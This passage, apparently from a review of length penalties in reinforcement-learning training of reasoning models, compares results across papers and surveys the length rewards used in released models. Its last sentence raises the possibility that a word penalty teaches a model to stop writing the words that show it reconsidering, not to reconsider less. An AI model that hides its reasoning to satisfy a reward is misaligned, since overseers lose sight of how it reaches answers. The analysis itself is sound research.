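The untrained model's average answer length differs between the two papers. Li and colleagues report 5,399 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,799 on AIME 2025, while Peng and colleagues report 4,662 and 12,158. Li and colleagues allowed test answers of up to 32,768 tokens and Peng and colleagues up to 16,384, which probably explains most of the gap. Comparing a trained model from Peng and colleagues with the baseline from Li and colleagues would count some of this difference as a saving.

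The starting model can also determine whether a method trains stably. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that DRPO and the original GRPO loss were unstable, though both worked on the DeepSeek model. Both methods give more weight to tokens in short answers, which makes updates unstable when lengths vary widely. For answers to the same question, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the Qwen model and 45% for the DeepSeek model.

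Some problems are unrelated to the reward. In other preliminary runs on the Qwen model, length and accuracy both declined when the trainer made 16 small updates from each batch of fresh answers instead of one. Nohara and colleagues traced the instability partly to small differences between the probabilities computed by the software that generates the answers and those computed by the software that trains on them. Training on the DeepSeek model also failed twice in the 16-bit number format BF16 but succeeded in FP16, another 16-bit format. One ALP run with the heaviest reported weight failed but an identical second run finished, so a team that saw only the first might reasonably have blamed the length penalty.

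### Compare curves, not single scores

Most methods have a setting that trades accuracy against answer length, so a single score mostly reflects the setting the designer chose. In *ExpThink*, for example, correct but wordy answers keep only part of their reward. Letting them keep 70% made answers over 50% longer than with the default setting and raised accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 points. Many papers claim smaller advantages than that over rival methods.

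A fair test trains each design with several strengths of length reward and compares accuracy at lengths that both reach. Suppose design A scores 60% with 4,000 tokens and design B scores 63% with 5,000. If A scores 64% with 6,000 tokens under a weaker length reward, it would probably score about 62% with 5,000, so B's lead at equal length would be about one point instead of three. One design may also be better for short answers and the other for long ones.

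Some papers combine accuracy and length into one efficiency score, which hides the trade-off between them. Peng and colleagues and the DRPO team both report an "accuracy-efficiency score" that adds the percentage reduction in length and subtracts a multiple of any percentage loss in accuracy. The multiple is 5 in one paper and 10 in the other. A model that cuts length by 40% and loses 5% of its accuracy would score +0.15 with a multiple of 5 and −0.10 with a multiple of 10. One paper also measures the changes against the model before training, while the other measures them against the same training without a length term.

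The DRPO team, Li and colleagues (not the group behind GR³), plotted curves using three penalty strengths for each method they trained. DRPO clearly outperformed both ALP and the penalty from Arora and Zanette, whereas Nohara and colleagues found little difference. Curves can also give conflicting results when the experiments differ. The DRPO team limited answers to 8,000 tokens even in testing and reported each run's most accurate checkpoint, while Nohara and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in testing and compared models after a fixed number of steps.

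The ALP results differ most across the comparisons. In the DRPO comparison, β = 10⁻⁷ gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model an efficiency score of −1.4, which implies that the model lost between 14% and 24% of its accuracy if its answers became shorter. Nohara and colleagues used weights up to a thousand times larger. The DRPO paper doesn't list dynamic sampling among its settings, so uniform groups may have supplied most of the length pressure in its ALP runs. If so, the penalty in those runs was quite different from the one in Nohara and colleagues' runs, even though the reward formula was the same.

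When two designs produce answers of nearly equal length, the difference in accuracy can be small. On MATH-500, Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, scored 86.2% with 3,248 tokens, and a model trained with ThinkPrune's 4,000-token cap scored 85.5% with 3,235. With four answers to each of 500 questions, sampling error alone could produce that 0.7-point difference. On AMC, DDCA led by 3.5 points but used about 450 more tokens.

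A good curve, with five penalty strengths and three training runs at each, would take 15 runs per design and model. The slowest runs in Nohara and colleagues' study took at least 576 GPU-hours, so at that rate a single curve would take about 8,600 GPU-hours. Understandably, few teams do this for a rival's method, but without such tests, small differences between fairly safe designs shouldn't carry much weight. There is stronger evidence that a bad combination of penalty and update can ruin a run.

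### Length terms in released models

Developers of released models haven't settled on one design either. Kimi k1.5's length reward compares lengths within a group, and Apriel-Reasoner's scales the penalty by the solve rate. More recent models vary at least as much.

*FrogNano* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, uses a correct-only gate. A successful attempt earns the full reward up to N tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of n tokens earns

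1 − α·ln(n/N)

A failed attempt earns zero at any length, and one that solves the task but hits a limit on length, turns or time earns 0.5.

Each doubling of length beyond N lowers the reward by the same amount, about 0.07 if α is 0.1, so each extra token is penalized less as the attempt gets longer. The allowance N doesn't depend on the group, so it doesn't shrink as the model's answers get shorter. Before applying the length penalty, the trainer drops groups whose attempts all have the same original task reward. The design therefore never rewards a failed attempt for being short, but it also puts no direct pressure on length in tasks the model always solves.

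*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a length budget for each question, set to the median length of correct answers from earlier versions of the model. The developers subtract a penalty that depends on this budget and the current solve rate, rather than using a gate. They keep the maximum penalty below 1 so that a correct answer always outranks a wrong one, but this doesn't guarantee how wrong answers rank against each other.

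*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's length control for training on human preferences, where there may be no single correct answer. The model's reasoning had grown rapidly even though the judge was given only the final response and so couldn't have been rewarding long reasoning directly. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses with shorter reasoning than the rest of the group, centered so that the bonuses sum to zero. A separate bonus for concise reasoning and concise answers goes only to high-quality responses. The first bonus has no such quality requirement, so it can still favor the shortest of several poor responses.

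One run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) penalizes length only in responses at or below their group's mean reward, which is nearly the reverse of a correct-only design. The penalty starts at 32,768 tokens and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152. When every response in a group fails equally, finishing below 32,768 tokens is an advantage, but being even shorter adds nothing. The trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its intended size. Late in the run, the researchers added a small length term based on comparisons within the group. Two of the study's five runs had no reward shaping.

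Whether a penalty applies only to correct attempts can vary even within one project. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists penalties on tool calls, not tokens, for several specialist models. The penalty covers every attempt for knowledge work, but only correct attempts for search and general tool use.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on particular words instead of length. Mellum2's developers wanted a version that answers without visible deliberation, so they reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that the answers also became much shorter. The word count can't show whether the model reconsidered its work less often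 or only stopped writing the words that reveal it.
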